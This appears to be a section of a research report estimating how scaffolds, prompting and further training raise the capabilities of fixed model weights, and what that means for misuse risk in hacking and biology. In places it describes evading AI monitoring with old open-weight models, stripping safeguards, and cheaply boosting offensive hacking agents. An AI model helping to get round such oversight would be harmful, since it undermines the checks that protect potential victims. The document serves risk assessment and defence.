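Davidson and colleagues made 13 such estimates, most of them above 5 and many above 20. The one-time cost of further training was usually less than 1% of the cost of pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Running costs varied more. Some techniques added nothing to the cost of an answer, while others multiplied it by 100 or more. The table gives a selection.

| Technique | Highest well-supported gain | Other estimates | One-time cost (share of training computation) | Cost per answer |
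|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | > 20 (facts, mathematics, dates) | None in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | > 26 (a set of language tests) | About 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | > 9 on several tests | 1.2 to 2 with later models | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible actions | > 10 (short programs) | About 400 on multi-step questions, from two data points | None | 80 times |
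| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | > 26 (school mathematics) | Not estimated | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | > 67 (hard mathematics) | About 5 on easier tests | 10% | Unchanged |

Only the two prompting techniques and LATS leave the weights unchanged. The best-of-100 method needs a second trained model, and the others retrain the original.

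The gains are narrow because each technique fixes a particular weakness. A calculator helps when arithmetic is the obstacle, whereas more pre-training tends to improve almost everything a little. A gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training. Similar techniques may work in other fields, though. For example, developers could train an answer-checking model on instructions for biology experiments as well as on mathematics.

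A very high figure can also come from a test on which larger models hardly improve, because matching even a modest enhancement would then take an enormous amount of extra training. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated a gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics for cleaned training text combined with majority voting, and they treat such numbers as implausible. For many agents, the measure can't be calculated at all. A bare language model can't run laboratory equipment however long its developer trains it, so there is no *C*′ to estimate.

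The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning depends heavily on which models are compared. The gain of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, making a smaller model with better prompting look stronger by comparison. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they got gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth result was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

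Two techniques often prevent the same errors, so multiplying their separate gains can overstate their combined effect. If writing out the steps has already stopped a model from making a mistake, a checker can't improve the result by catching it. Multiplying the gains from solved examples, step-by-step reasoning and best-of-100 selection would give 26 × 9 × 26, or about 6,000. In one surveyed case, the developers of AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, added six techniques one at a time to a model with a billion weights. Its success rate rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, but three of the additions lowered it slightly. Together, the six were worth a factor of about 6. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish in this way, although few studies report results for techniques both singly and in combination.

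### GPT-3 in retrospect

Looking back at one old model avoids some of these problems because the starting point stays the same. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020 in several sizes, and researchers kept finding ways to improve it over the next two years.

| Date | Technique | Result with GPT-3 | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Solved examples in the prompt | A version with 6.7 billion weights beat the full model without examples | > 26 |
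| October 2021 | Best-of-100 selection | A version with 6 billion weights beat the full model on school mathematics | > 26 |
| December 2021 | Training to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Answers to open questions improved more than they did from a 13-fold increase in size | About 13 |
| January 2022 | Step-by-step reasoning | Estimate available only for other models | About 9, or 1.2 to 2 |
| March 2022 | Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | A version with 1.3 billion weights beat the full model on summaries and truthfulness | > 130 |

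These are large numbers for 22 months, but they are weaker evidence about the fixed weights than they seem. The use of solved examples was introduced with the model, so a careful tester could have included it at release. Web browsing and instruction tuning changed the weights. Step-by-step prompting is the only later technique in the table that needed no training, and its gain shrinks the most with better data. Most of the estimates also come from improving a small version of GPT-3 until it overtook the full model, so they don't directly show how much the full model gained.

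Instruction tuning has the largest reported gain, more than 3,900, measured by how often human judges preferred the model's answers. Davidson and colleagues multiplied two bounds to get this figure, 30 for training on good examples and 130 for reinforcement learning. They consider it too optimistic because the training targeted exactly what the judges were measuring. On many standard language tests, the same training made little or no difference.

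GPT-3 therefore became much more useful after 2020, mostly through further training, though the gains varied widely across tasks. This record doesn't show the total improvement, because no experiment combined all the techniques on the full model.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on coding tests

Coding tests show the effect of scaffolds more clearly, because several teams ran the same models in successive designs. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) collects results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The scaffolds in the table all leave the model's weights unchanged. In CodeT, the model writes tests and uses them to choose among its programs. Parsel splits a problem into small functions, and Reflexion has the model comment on a failed attempt before trying again. ReAct is the simple loop described earlier.

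| Scaffold | Scaffold's date | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.1% | 67% to 87% |
| CodeT | July 2022 | | 81.1% |
| ReAct | October 2022 | 56.9% | |
| Parsel with CodeT | December 2022 | | 85.1% |
| Reflexion | March 2023 | 68.1% | 91.0% |
| LATS | October 2023 | 86.9% | 94.4% |

GPT-3.5 improved by almost 39 points and beat three of the four published scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computation to train, and the survey's gain of more than 10 for LATS is based on that ratio. But at the time, Reflexion used roughly 30 times the computation of a single answer, and LATS used between 80 and 168 times.

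GPT-4's gain depends on which starting score one accepts. *AutoDev* (2024), which describes another coding scaffold, reports a rise from 67% to 91.5%. *Reflexion* (2023) reports a rise from 80.1% to 91.0%, less than half the gain, though the final scores are almost equal. GPT-3.5's starting score also varies between papers. *AgentCoder* (2023) reports 57.3% without a scaffold, nine points more than in the table, and 79.9% with separate agents for writing programs and tests. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) found smaller discrepancies in the published scores of other models.

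Reflexion's success on HumanEval didn't carry over to MBPP, a similar set of Python problems, where GPT-4 did worse with the scaffold than without it. Reflexion relies on tests that the model writes for itself, and when a wrong program passes faulty tests, the agent submits it and stops.

SWE-bench gives a cleaner comparison because researchers used the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo on the same 300 software bugs. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of connecting the model to the code, and *CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) added a fourth a month later. *UTBoost* (2025) rechecked the leaderboard with stricter tests, which lowered the scores only slightly.

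| Scaffold | Bugs fixed | With stricter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Search for relevant files, then one answer | 2.67% | |
| Plain command line | 11.00% | |
| SWE-agent (May 2024) | 18.00% | 17.33% |
| CodeR (June 2024) | 28.33% | 26.67% |

SWE-agent replaced commands designed for people with a few simple ones designed for a model. Its file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, and its editor rejects any change that breaks the program's syntax. Without the special editor, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. But a search command that showed matches one by one made the agent do worse, because it tended to look through all of them and run out of budget. It scored 12.0% with that command and 15.7% with no special search command.

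CodeR divides the work among five agents, which reproduce the bug, locate it, edit the code, check the result and manage the process. They follow a plan people wrote in advance. On a sample of 50 bugs, Chen and colleagues found that removing the roles and the plan cut the number fixed from 11 to five. CodeR cost an average of $3.09 per attempt, compared with $2.51 for SWE-agent.

The same weights fixed ten times as many bugs within about seven months of their release. But nearly a third of the rise came from letting the model run commands, which is a one-time change. On SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bugs, the best of the GPT-4o results mentioned earlier was 38.8%, while *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists 82.6% for GPT-5.5 in a minimal scaffold. Most of that gain required a new model, unless the best scaffolds of 2026 would lift GPT-4o far above its old scores.

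### Three illustrations

None of these records covers five years, but we can work out what different patterns of progress would imply over that time. Let *G* be the total compute-equivalent gain after *t* years.

In the *one-off* case, someone finds a single good improvement in the first year and nothing afterwards adds to it:

*G* = 5

In the *levelling-off* case, gains come quickly at first and then approach a limit of 100. The time constant is two years, which means that every two years the logarithm of the gain covers about 63% of the distance it still has to go:

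ln *G* = ln 100 × (1 − e^(−*t*/2))

In the *steady* case, the gain triples every year:

*G* = 3ᵗ

A gain of 69 or 243 means little by itself, so it helps to ask how long developers of leading models take to raise their training computation by that much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, so the conversion is

years of growth = ln *G* / ln 5

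The range in the last column uses the 90% interval that Epoch AI gives for this rate, from fourfold to sixfold.

| Case | Gain after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Five-year gain in years of frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 (0.9 to 1.2) |
| Levelling-off | 6 | 18 | 36 | 54 | 69 | 2.6 (2.4 to 3.0) |
| Steady | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 3.4 (3.1 to 4.0) |

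These calculations are not forecasts. Nobody has measured any of the inputs for a whole system over five years, and the limit of 100 is arbitrary.

In all three cases, the old model becomes more capable than it was at release but falls further behind the newest one, because the computation behind the largest training runs would grow 3,125-fold over the same five years. After two years, the levelling-off case has gained twice as much as the steady case, which only moves ahead in the fourth year. Someone who extrapolated from a model's first two years could therefore easily pick the wrong pattern.

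The conversion counts only computation. Newer models also benefit from better training methods, and if these tripled the value of each unit of computation every year, as in the earlier illustration, a 243-fold gain would equal only about two years of progress at the frontier. If computation grew more slowly, the same gain would equal more years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs probably aren't worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer but the other sources of growth continued, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a 243-fold gain would equal 4.3 years.

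Some recent evidence suggests that better scaffolds give a one-off gain. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours and one high-end chip for each run. Letting the model run code and read files directly produced by far the largest gain, and no further addition improved performance significantly. On a set of 14 tasks, a single agent with a few tools won a medal in 55.7% of attempts. The rate was 45.2% when the agent was encouraged to delegate work to sub-agents, and 33.3% for three agents that could send each other messages. The simple agent also matched or beat four elaborate published scaffolds with every frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the four did better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

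The flat scores over 35 successive releases of one scaffold, mentioned earlier, suggest the same thing. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that releases with many new features tended to fix more bugs, but the gains didn't last into later versions. The five scaffold projects they surveyed put out between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so the 35 releases probably span less than six months, which makes them weak evidence about five years.

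Davidson and colleagues think majority voting and picking the best of several answers may be one-time gains, because there may not be a much better way to choose an answer. They expect other techniques to keep improving. For example, checking a mathematical solution step by step, rather than by its final answer, gave another factor of about 8 on top of the earlier best-of-100 method.

For frozen weights and a single kind of task, the one-off and levelling-off cases seem to fit the evidence better than the steady one. For the gain to triple every year, researchers would have to keep finding new ideas that help as much as reasoning training did, and reasoning training worked by changing the weights.

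### An attempt at a forecast

Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate from data how much more capable a published or stolen model would become each year as people added new techniques to it. They did the work for SaferAI, which was developing quantitative risk assessments for leading AI models, and published it to get comments before running experiments.

They started from the survey's figures, added some scaffolds and training methods, and adjusted each gain to an imagined "average task". They then sorted the techniques into five groups and estimated a total for each. By October 2023, these totals were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools. To combine them, they took the largest total in full and counted each smaller one for less:

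*G* = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

Here *C*₀ is the largest total, *C*₄ is the smallest, and *M* represents how well the groups combine. If *M* is 1, the gains multiply in full. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, partly by intuition. With their totals, the formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000, whereas plain multiplication would give about 860 million.

The trend from 2020 to 2023 was an estimated increase of roughly tenfold a year. Other values of *M* they considered defensible gave fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously.

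Most of the inputs to the trend were guesses, and the techniques came from experiments on different models, so it doesn't follow any one set of weights. Researchers also used increasing amounts of computation per answer over the period, which accounts for part of the apparent progress. Almost nothing is known about how well techniques combine. In the one case that Lifland and colleagues could check, LATS and ReAct had separate gains of about 400x and 4x on multi-step questions and a combined gain of about 1,850x, slightly more than the product. The researchers had expected the two techniques to overlap heavily.

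A tenfold yearly gain also runs into limits that the authors describe. They think making GPT-2, a 2019 model, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming would be practically impossible, which would keep GPT-2's possible gain on that task below 10,000-fold. At tenfold a year, it would reach that figure in four years.

The estimate is much lower if the weights are strictly frozen and only prompting and scaffolds count. The same formula then gives a combined gain of about 440-fold by October 2023. Putting solved examples in the prompt had already provided a 26-fold gain by May 2020. The remaining factor of 17, spread over nearly three and a half years, is a little more than twofold a year, which is below even the steady illustration. This estimate relies on the same guesswork as the original figures, but it suggests that most of the tenfold trend came from methods that need further training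 or a second trained model.

Lifland and colleagues concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They proposed to hold a few base models fixed, run every combination of techniques on a range of benchmarks, and directly study performance on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities. They also came to doubt the compute-equivalent gain as a measure over long periods and recommended tracking raw scores instead.

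### Whether anyone would do the work

These calculations all assume that people keep improving the old model. They usually move to a better one, so gains that are technically possible never happen. CodeR came out a month after GPT-4o, and entries that used GPT-4o soon ranked above CodeR on the same leaderboard. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that companies build coding scaffolds largely to show off their current models. Even a person with harmful aims would normally do better to switch to the newer model than to spend months improving the old one.

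Old models can benefit from work meant for other models. SWE-agent, though designed around GPT-4 Turbo, also helped Claude 3 Opus, which fixed 13.0% of the bugs with it, up from 4.3% with file search alone. But Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, too few for a long repair session, and it performed poorly. A scaffold designed for the models of 2031 may likewise require abilities that a 2026 model lacks.

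The automated search for scaffolds described earlier reduces the work of deliberately maintaining an old model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini improved its own scaffold, but stronger models built much better ones for it. The most successful scaffolds encoded the task's structure, so the small model no longer had to work it out. If a future model can build such a scaffold for an old one in an afternoon, one person with a reason to use the old model could maintain it without a community of enthusiasts.

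One reason to keep using an old open-weight model is to avoid the monitoring that comes with better hosted models. Newer open-weight models may replace the old one for most purposes, but not if their developers have removed the knowledge or behaviour that the user wants.

Someone who steals a model's weights is in a similar position. They can't get the company's next version without another theft, so improving the stolen copy may be their best option. A state or a well-funded criminal group could pay for years of work on it.

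The objection is much weaker if developers stop training new models, whether because of a law, an agreement or a shortage of chips. Users then have no better model to switch to, and the engineers who used to train models can work on the existing ones. Since 2020, a better model has always been about to appear, so the record from those years may understate how fast old weights would improve under a halt.

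## When a gain in capability becomes a gain in risk

Better scaffolds and cheaper computation can make an old model more capable, but the model becomes more dangerous only if someone can use the gain to cause harm. That person needs access, a motive, an affordable method, and a target whose defences haven't improved as much. The argument's third and fourth premises assume that these conditions hold, which they do much better for some kinds of harm than for others.

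### What risk depends on

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the path from an AI system to harm in five steps. Developers create a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, the use succeeds, and the success leads to wider damage. For deliberate misuse, a simple product captures most of this:

expected harm per year = *N* × *A* × *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

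*N* is the number of people who can use the model and want to do harm, and *A* is the number of attempts each of them can afford. *p* is the chance that an attempt would succeed against an undefended target, *d* is the share of otherwise successful attempts that defences stop, and *L* is the damage from each success. A better scaffold mainly raises *p*, but it can also raise *A* by making each attempt cheaper.

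The numbers in this table are invented, and *L* stays the same throughout.

| Situation | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate if undefended | Share stopped by defences | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 100 | 100 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Better scaffold | 100 | 100 | 2% | 50% | 100 |
| Better scaffold and better defences | 100 | 100 | 2% | 90% | 20 |
| The same, with attempts at a fifth of the price | 100 | 500 | 2% | 90% | 100 |
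| Better scaffold, and the company bans 90 of the attackers | 10 | 100 | 2% | 50% | 10 |

In the third row, the model is twice as capable as at release, but successful attacks have fallen by 60%. In the fourth row, the model is no more capable than in the third, but cheaper attempts have multiplied the risk by five.

To cancel out a gain in capability, defences have to cut the share of attacks that get through by the same factor. To offset a tenfold gain, defences that stop half of all attacks would have to stop 95%, and defences that already stop 90% would have to stop 99%.

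The factors influence one another. An attack that becomes profitable attracts new attackers, and a visible rise in attacks leads defenders to spend more. A single factor close to zero keeps the product small, even if the others rise. For example, a model that gives perfect instructions for a weapon adds little risk as long as nobody can get the materials.

### Hacking

Gains in capability translate most directly into gains in risk in hacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, so repeated attempts are worthwhile. Attackers also have money to spend on computation, since ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year.

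Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent on a very small budget, without outside information or help from a stronger model. With eight hours on one high-end chip, they raised the agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40% in relative terms. A relative gain of 40% would raise a score of 50% to 70%, for example, not to 90%. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei puts the cost at about $36 and notes that the most promising method leaves the weights unchanged. The test set had only 36 puzzles, from a competition for high-school students, so the result shows that improvement is cheap but not that the improved agent was dangerous.

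Some targets also react to failure. An account may lock after several wrong passwords, for example. Wei and colleagues point out that repeated attempts lose much of their value against such targets, so the attacker has to practise elsewhere and succeed the first time. Such defences reduce *A* without any change to the model, but they protect only the targets that use them, so an attacker who will accept any victim can try another.

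AISI has run a more realistic test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

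The jump from no successes to complete success came with new weights, and the test doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done with a better scaffold. AISI said, though, that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve its reported results.

Recent real attacks owe more to wider access and lower cost than to new abilities. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to automated hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks are scaffolds first built for organisations to test their own security. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't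 already get. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agency advised putting basic security first, for example by limiting what outsiders can reach from the internet and fixing weaknesses in what remains exposed.

The number of attempts rose much more than the skill behind each one. Infosecurity Magazine cites a count of 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 computers, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

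This is the clearest evidence for the premise about reach, because people are using scaffolds and published weights together to do harm. It is weaker evidence about any one fixed model, because the NCSC's statement doesn't separate the effect of better scaffolds from that of newer open-weight models or lower prices, and all three changed during 2026.

### Biology

A hacker does nearly all the work on a computer. Someone who wants to make a dangerous organism also has to work in a laboratory, where a better scaffold may not help much.

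*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the skills needed to produce a virus, such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive. Half could use the internet but not AI, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

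The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any single task.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. After seeing the results, the team designed an analysis pooling all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

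Better software could remove some of the obstacles they met. The models often gave wrong answers on a task that depended on exact data, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Two in five never showed a model a picture of their work. A scaffold could check answers against a database or prompt users for a photograph at the right moment. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer such mistakes.

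Other obstacles were physical, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because these skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The trial also provided a working laboratory and an inventory of materials, which someone outside it would have to obtain.

Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of getting the information right and a 10% chance of then doing the practical work correctly, so the chance of success is 4%. Software that makes the information perfect raises this to 10%, the most that better information can achieve. Hacking usually has no separate practical step, so the whole gain in capability becomes a gain in risk.

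The line between the two kinds of obstacle can move. A scaffold connected to automated laboratory equipment, like the early GPT-4 chemistry agent that Davidson and colleagues described, does some of the practical work for anyone who can get the equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate what models could do with added scaffolds and such tools, or what the worst case might be. If a single success could start an epidemic, a small rise in a very low success rate might add more to the total risk than thousands of extra computer break-ins.

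A failed biology experiment can also take days and use up materials, whereas a hacker can often try again within minutes for a few dollars. Cheaper inference therefore does much less to increase the number of attempts in biology.

### Hosted, stolen and published weights

How far a later improvement spreads, and whether anyone can stop it, depends on who holds the weights.

| | Hosted | Stolen | Open-weight |
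|---|---|---|---|
| Who can improve the scaffold | Customers, within the limits of the service | The thieves and anyone they share the weights with | Anyone |
| Who can retrain the weights | The company, and customers it allows to fine-tune a copy | The thieves and anyone they share the weights with | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Who can monitor use | The company | Nobody outside the group | Nobody, once a user runs a private copy |
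| Whether access can be withdrawn | Yes, though banned users may find a way back | Only by recovering every copy | No |
| What can be done if a later scaffold proves dangerous | Restrict or retire the model | Protect likely targets | Protect likely targets |

A company that hosts a model can correct an overly optimistic release assessment if it notices the problem, but its control is far from complete. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets sell models stripped of their safeguards, and the NCSC mentions illegal resellers, so a banned user may be able to buy access from someone else. Wei also warns that a service that lets customers fine-tune a model or send unlimited queries gives attackers more ways to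 improve it.

Thieves are likely to be few but capable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the most likely. They have strong reasons to keep the weights to themselves, so *N* stays small, but they may be able to pay for years of scaffold work and skilled attacks. The company may not know about the theft, and then nobody would warn the targets.

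With open weights, anyone can make the improvement and share it for others to copy. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains that users can remove a model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that a developer who stops offering downloads only slows the model's spread. Licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese groups used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

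The most promising protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In research with two partners, AISI found that this was more than ten times as effective at resisting later harmful training as protections added at the end of training. It works by keeping knowledge out of the weights, so it offers less protection when the danger comes from general skill at planning or programming, which a better scaffold can use.

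Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so the decision to publish them has to allow for every later improvement. The case for a safety margin is strongest when releasing open weights.

### Defenders with newer models

Defenders benefit from progress too, and they can often use better models than their attackers. Pilz and colleagues explain why by describing two effects of better hardware and algorithms. The *access effect* is that training a model of any given ability becomes cheaper. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model.

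The two effects work together. By the time a small group can train a model with a dangerous ability, the largest developers have had models with that ability for a while and have since built stronger ones. They can look for the danger first, warn governments, and use the stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before others exploit them.

Pilz and colleagues were writing about new models, but their reasoning also applies to an old model that keeps improving. In the three five-year illustrations given earlier, the old model gained the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.4 years of growth in frontier training computation. The newest models would then be at least 1.6 years ahead, and further ahead if they could use the same scaffolds. A defender who can turn a new model into working protection in less time than that can stay ahead of the old model.

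*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that society can become safer without changing the models. Bernardi and colleagues divide the ways to do this into three groups, each affecting a different part of the formula.

| Kind of measure | Examples | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | A credible threat of punishment, limits on access to key materials | The number of attackers and attempts |
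| Defence | Staff training, software that flags suspicious messages | The share of attacks that get through |
| Remedy | Rapid repair plans, spare capacity in essential services | The damage from each success |

Controls on materials matter most in biology. Pilz and colleagues suggest restricting laboratory equipment and having suppliers check orders for synthetic DNA. These measures could stop an attacker who already has all the knowledge he needs, and they work no matter which model he uses or how good its scaffold becomes.

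The post *Thoughts on open source AI* takes this reasoning furthest. It imagines that the best open-weight model is always two years behind the best private one, and that trustworthy private models monitor the whole economy for attacks. Open weights would then pose little danger, because the stronger models would catch any serious attempt. The post proposes that a developer should test what harm a model could enable with the tools and fine-tuning its users will have, and publish the weights only once society has put the necessary protections in place. It endorses this plan only about halfway, mainly because evaluators might not anticipate every new danger.

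There is some evidence that defenders are using their advantage. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes an NCSC official who said the British government was using such models to find weaknesses that would once have taken weeks or months to uncover. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that in autumn 2026 AI helped reveal two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on, and that governments and companies began urgent work on updates.

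### Targets that can't keep up

Finding a flaw doesn't protect a system until its owner fixes it. In December 2026, after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with weaknesses "within hours, not days", as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. Many can't act that quickly. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes old equipment in energy and other essential services that wasn't designed to be connected to the internet. Some of it is hard to update or can't run modern security software. The NCSC advises owners to take systems offline if they can't scan, update or monitor them properly.

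A high average level of defence can hide the organisations that are still easy to attack. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations keep up with attackers and stop 99% of attacks, while the other 100 stop only 20%. If attackers choose their targets at random, 8.9% of attacks get through, but this rises to 80% if they can pick out the 100 weak organisations. AI makes it easier to search for weak targets, so attackers can succeed more often with a fixed model even if most organisations improve their security every year.

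Defenders are also slower to use AI than attackers. The NCSC expects AI-based defence to become the best answer to automated attacks, but thinks it will take a while to mature. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) starts from the fact that defenders can't use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason, which Pilz and colleagues raise, is that a defensive agent may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and both bring new risks. These risks matter less to attackers, who don't care if an agent breaks something on the victim's network.

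Some harms may favour the attacker even when the defender has the better model. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts how proteins behave might not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker system. The defender's lead also shrinks in fields where further progress adds little, because weaker models catch up. In such fields, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

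Sudden progress is harder to defend against than steady progress. A commenter on *Thoughts on open source AI* worried that advances in fine-tuning or scaffolds could quickly make a published model dangerous after evaluators had judged it safe, and put the chance of such a jump at perhaps 1% to 5%. *Thoughts on open source AI* itself raises a similar possibility, that an open-weight model could be harmless when helped by today's best private model but dangerous when helped by next year's. Experiments in which newer models wrote better scaffolds for older ones make this more plausible, although they tested ordinary tasks. If a new scaffold made an old model dangerous within a week, people could copy the scaffold as easily as any other software, while defenders would still have to update their systems one at a time.

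## Competition among developers and scaffold builders

Most people who build scaffolds are trying to win customers. Competition gives them a reason to keep improving models already in use and to release each improvement to the public quickly.

### Gaining ground between training runs

Training a leading model takes months, while an active scaffold project puts out several releases a week. A company whose model has fallen behind can therefore partly catch up by improving its scaffold before its next model is ready. Rivals see the new features as soon as they are released, and have to match them or risk losing customers.

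Claude Code shows how strong this pressure can be. Anthropic opened it to the general public in May 2025, and by February 2026 its annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion. According to CNBC (2026), its success led OpenAI, Google and xAI to invest heavily in rival tools. Anthropic also released better models over those months, so the revenue doesn't measure the value of the scaffold alone.

Outside companies can also make a developer's model more valuable. Cursor sells a scaffold for programming and Harvey sells one for legal work. Such companies bring business to the model's developer, but they can take it away by switching models. The security company Hacktron tried eight models in its own scaffold with switching in mind. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, explain that depending on frontier models had become risky, because a government might restrict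 a model's export or its developer might quietly limit its use for security work.

### Cheaper rivals or a more concentrated market

Good scaffolds could weaken the largest developers. If these scaffolds are cheap to make, a company could put one around an inexpensive model and compete with a frontier model, as small models did on some of the office tasks described earlier. Gundlach and colleagues consider this possible but think scaffolds are more likely to strengthen the largest developers, for three reasons.

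Scaffolds may add more to expensive models than to cheap ones, in which case the companies that can afford the most training would also gain the most from scaffolds. Gundlach and colleagues say their data can't establish that expensive models gain more, and the results described earlier are mixed: tailored scaffolds helped small models with repetitive office work, but only the strongest models gained consistently when rebuilding whole programs.

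They also expect good scaffolds to become expensive, as companies use more computation to search for better designs and as the designs use more models. The cost of a search depends mainly on the price of each attempt. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, a search tested three new scaffolds per round on 256 practice tasks for 40 rounds, or 30,720 attempts. At one cent per attempt, the search would cost about $300. At $10, the average for AISI's longest hacking runs, it would cost about $300,000. Small companies can afford to search for scaffolds that do routine office work, but perhaps not for ones that work on a problem for hours.

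The remaining reason is that a developer can train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust the scaffold to suit the model. Outsiders can't do both with a closed model. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to Apple's control of the App Store, which lets Apple favour its own applications. Anthropic could likewise train Claude to work best in the scaffolds it wants to succeed, and other companies' scaffolds might get worse results with each new model. Gundlach and colleagues can't show that this has happened, but two experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that joint training can bring large gains.

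### Training a model and its scaffold together

Ordinary scaffold search keeps the model *M* fixed and looks for a better scaffold *H*. Joint training looks for the best pair:

maximise over *M* and *H*: E[ *r*(*τ*, *x*) ]

As before, *r* is the score for an attempt *τ* at a task *x*. Kim and colleagues' WHALE, published in September 2026 and mentioned earlier for its mathematics results, improves the two parts in turn:

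1. The model attempts each training task eight times in the current scaffold.
2. A program checks the answers, and the model trains on its own successful attempts.
3. After about 60% of a pass through the training tasks, the weights stop changing.
4. Meta-Harness, the search method described earlier, runs for six rounds, with Claude Opus 4.7 writing three new scaffolds in each.
5. The best scaffold replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

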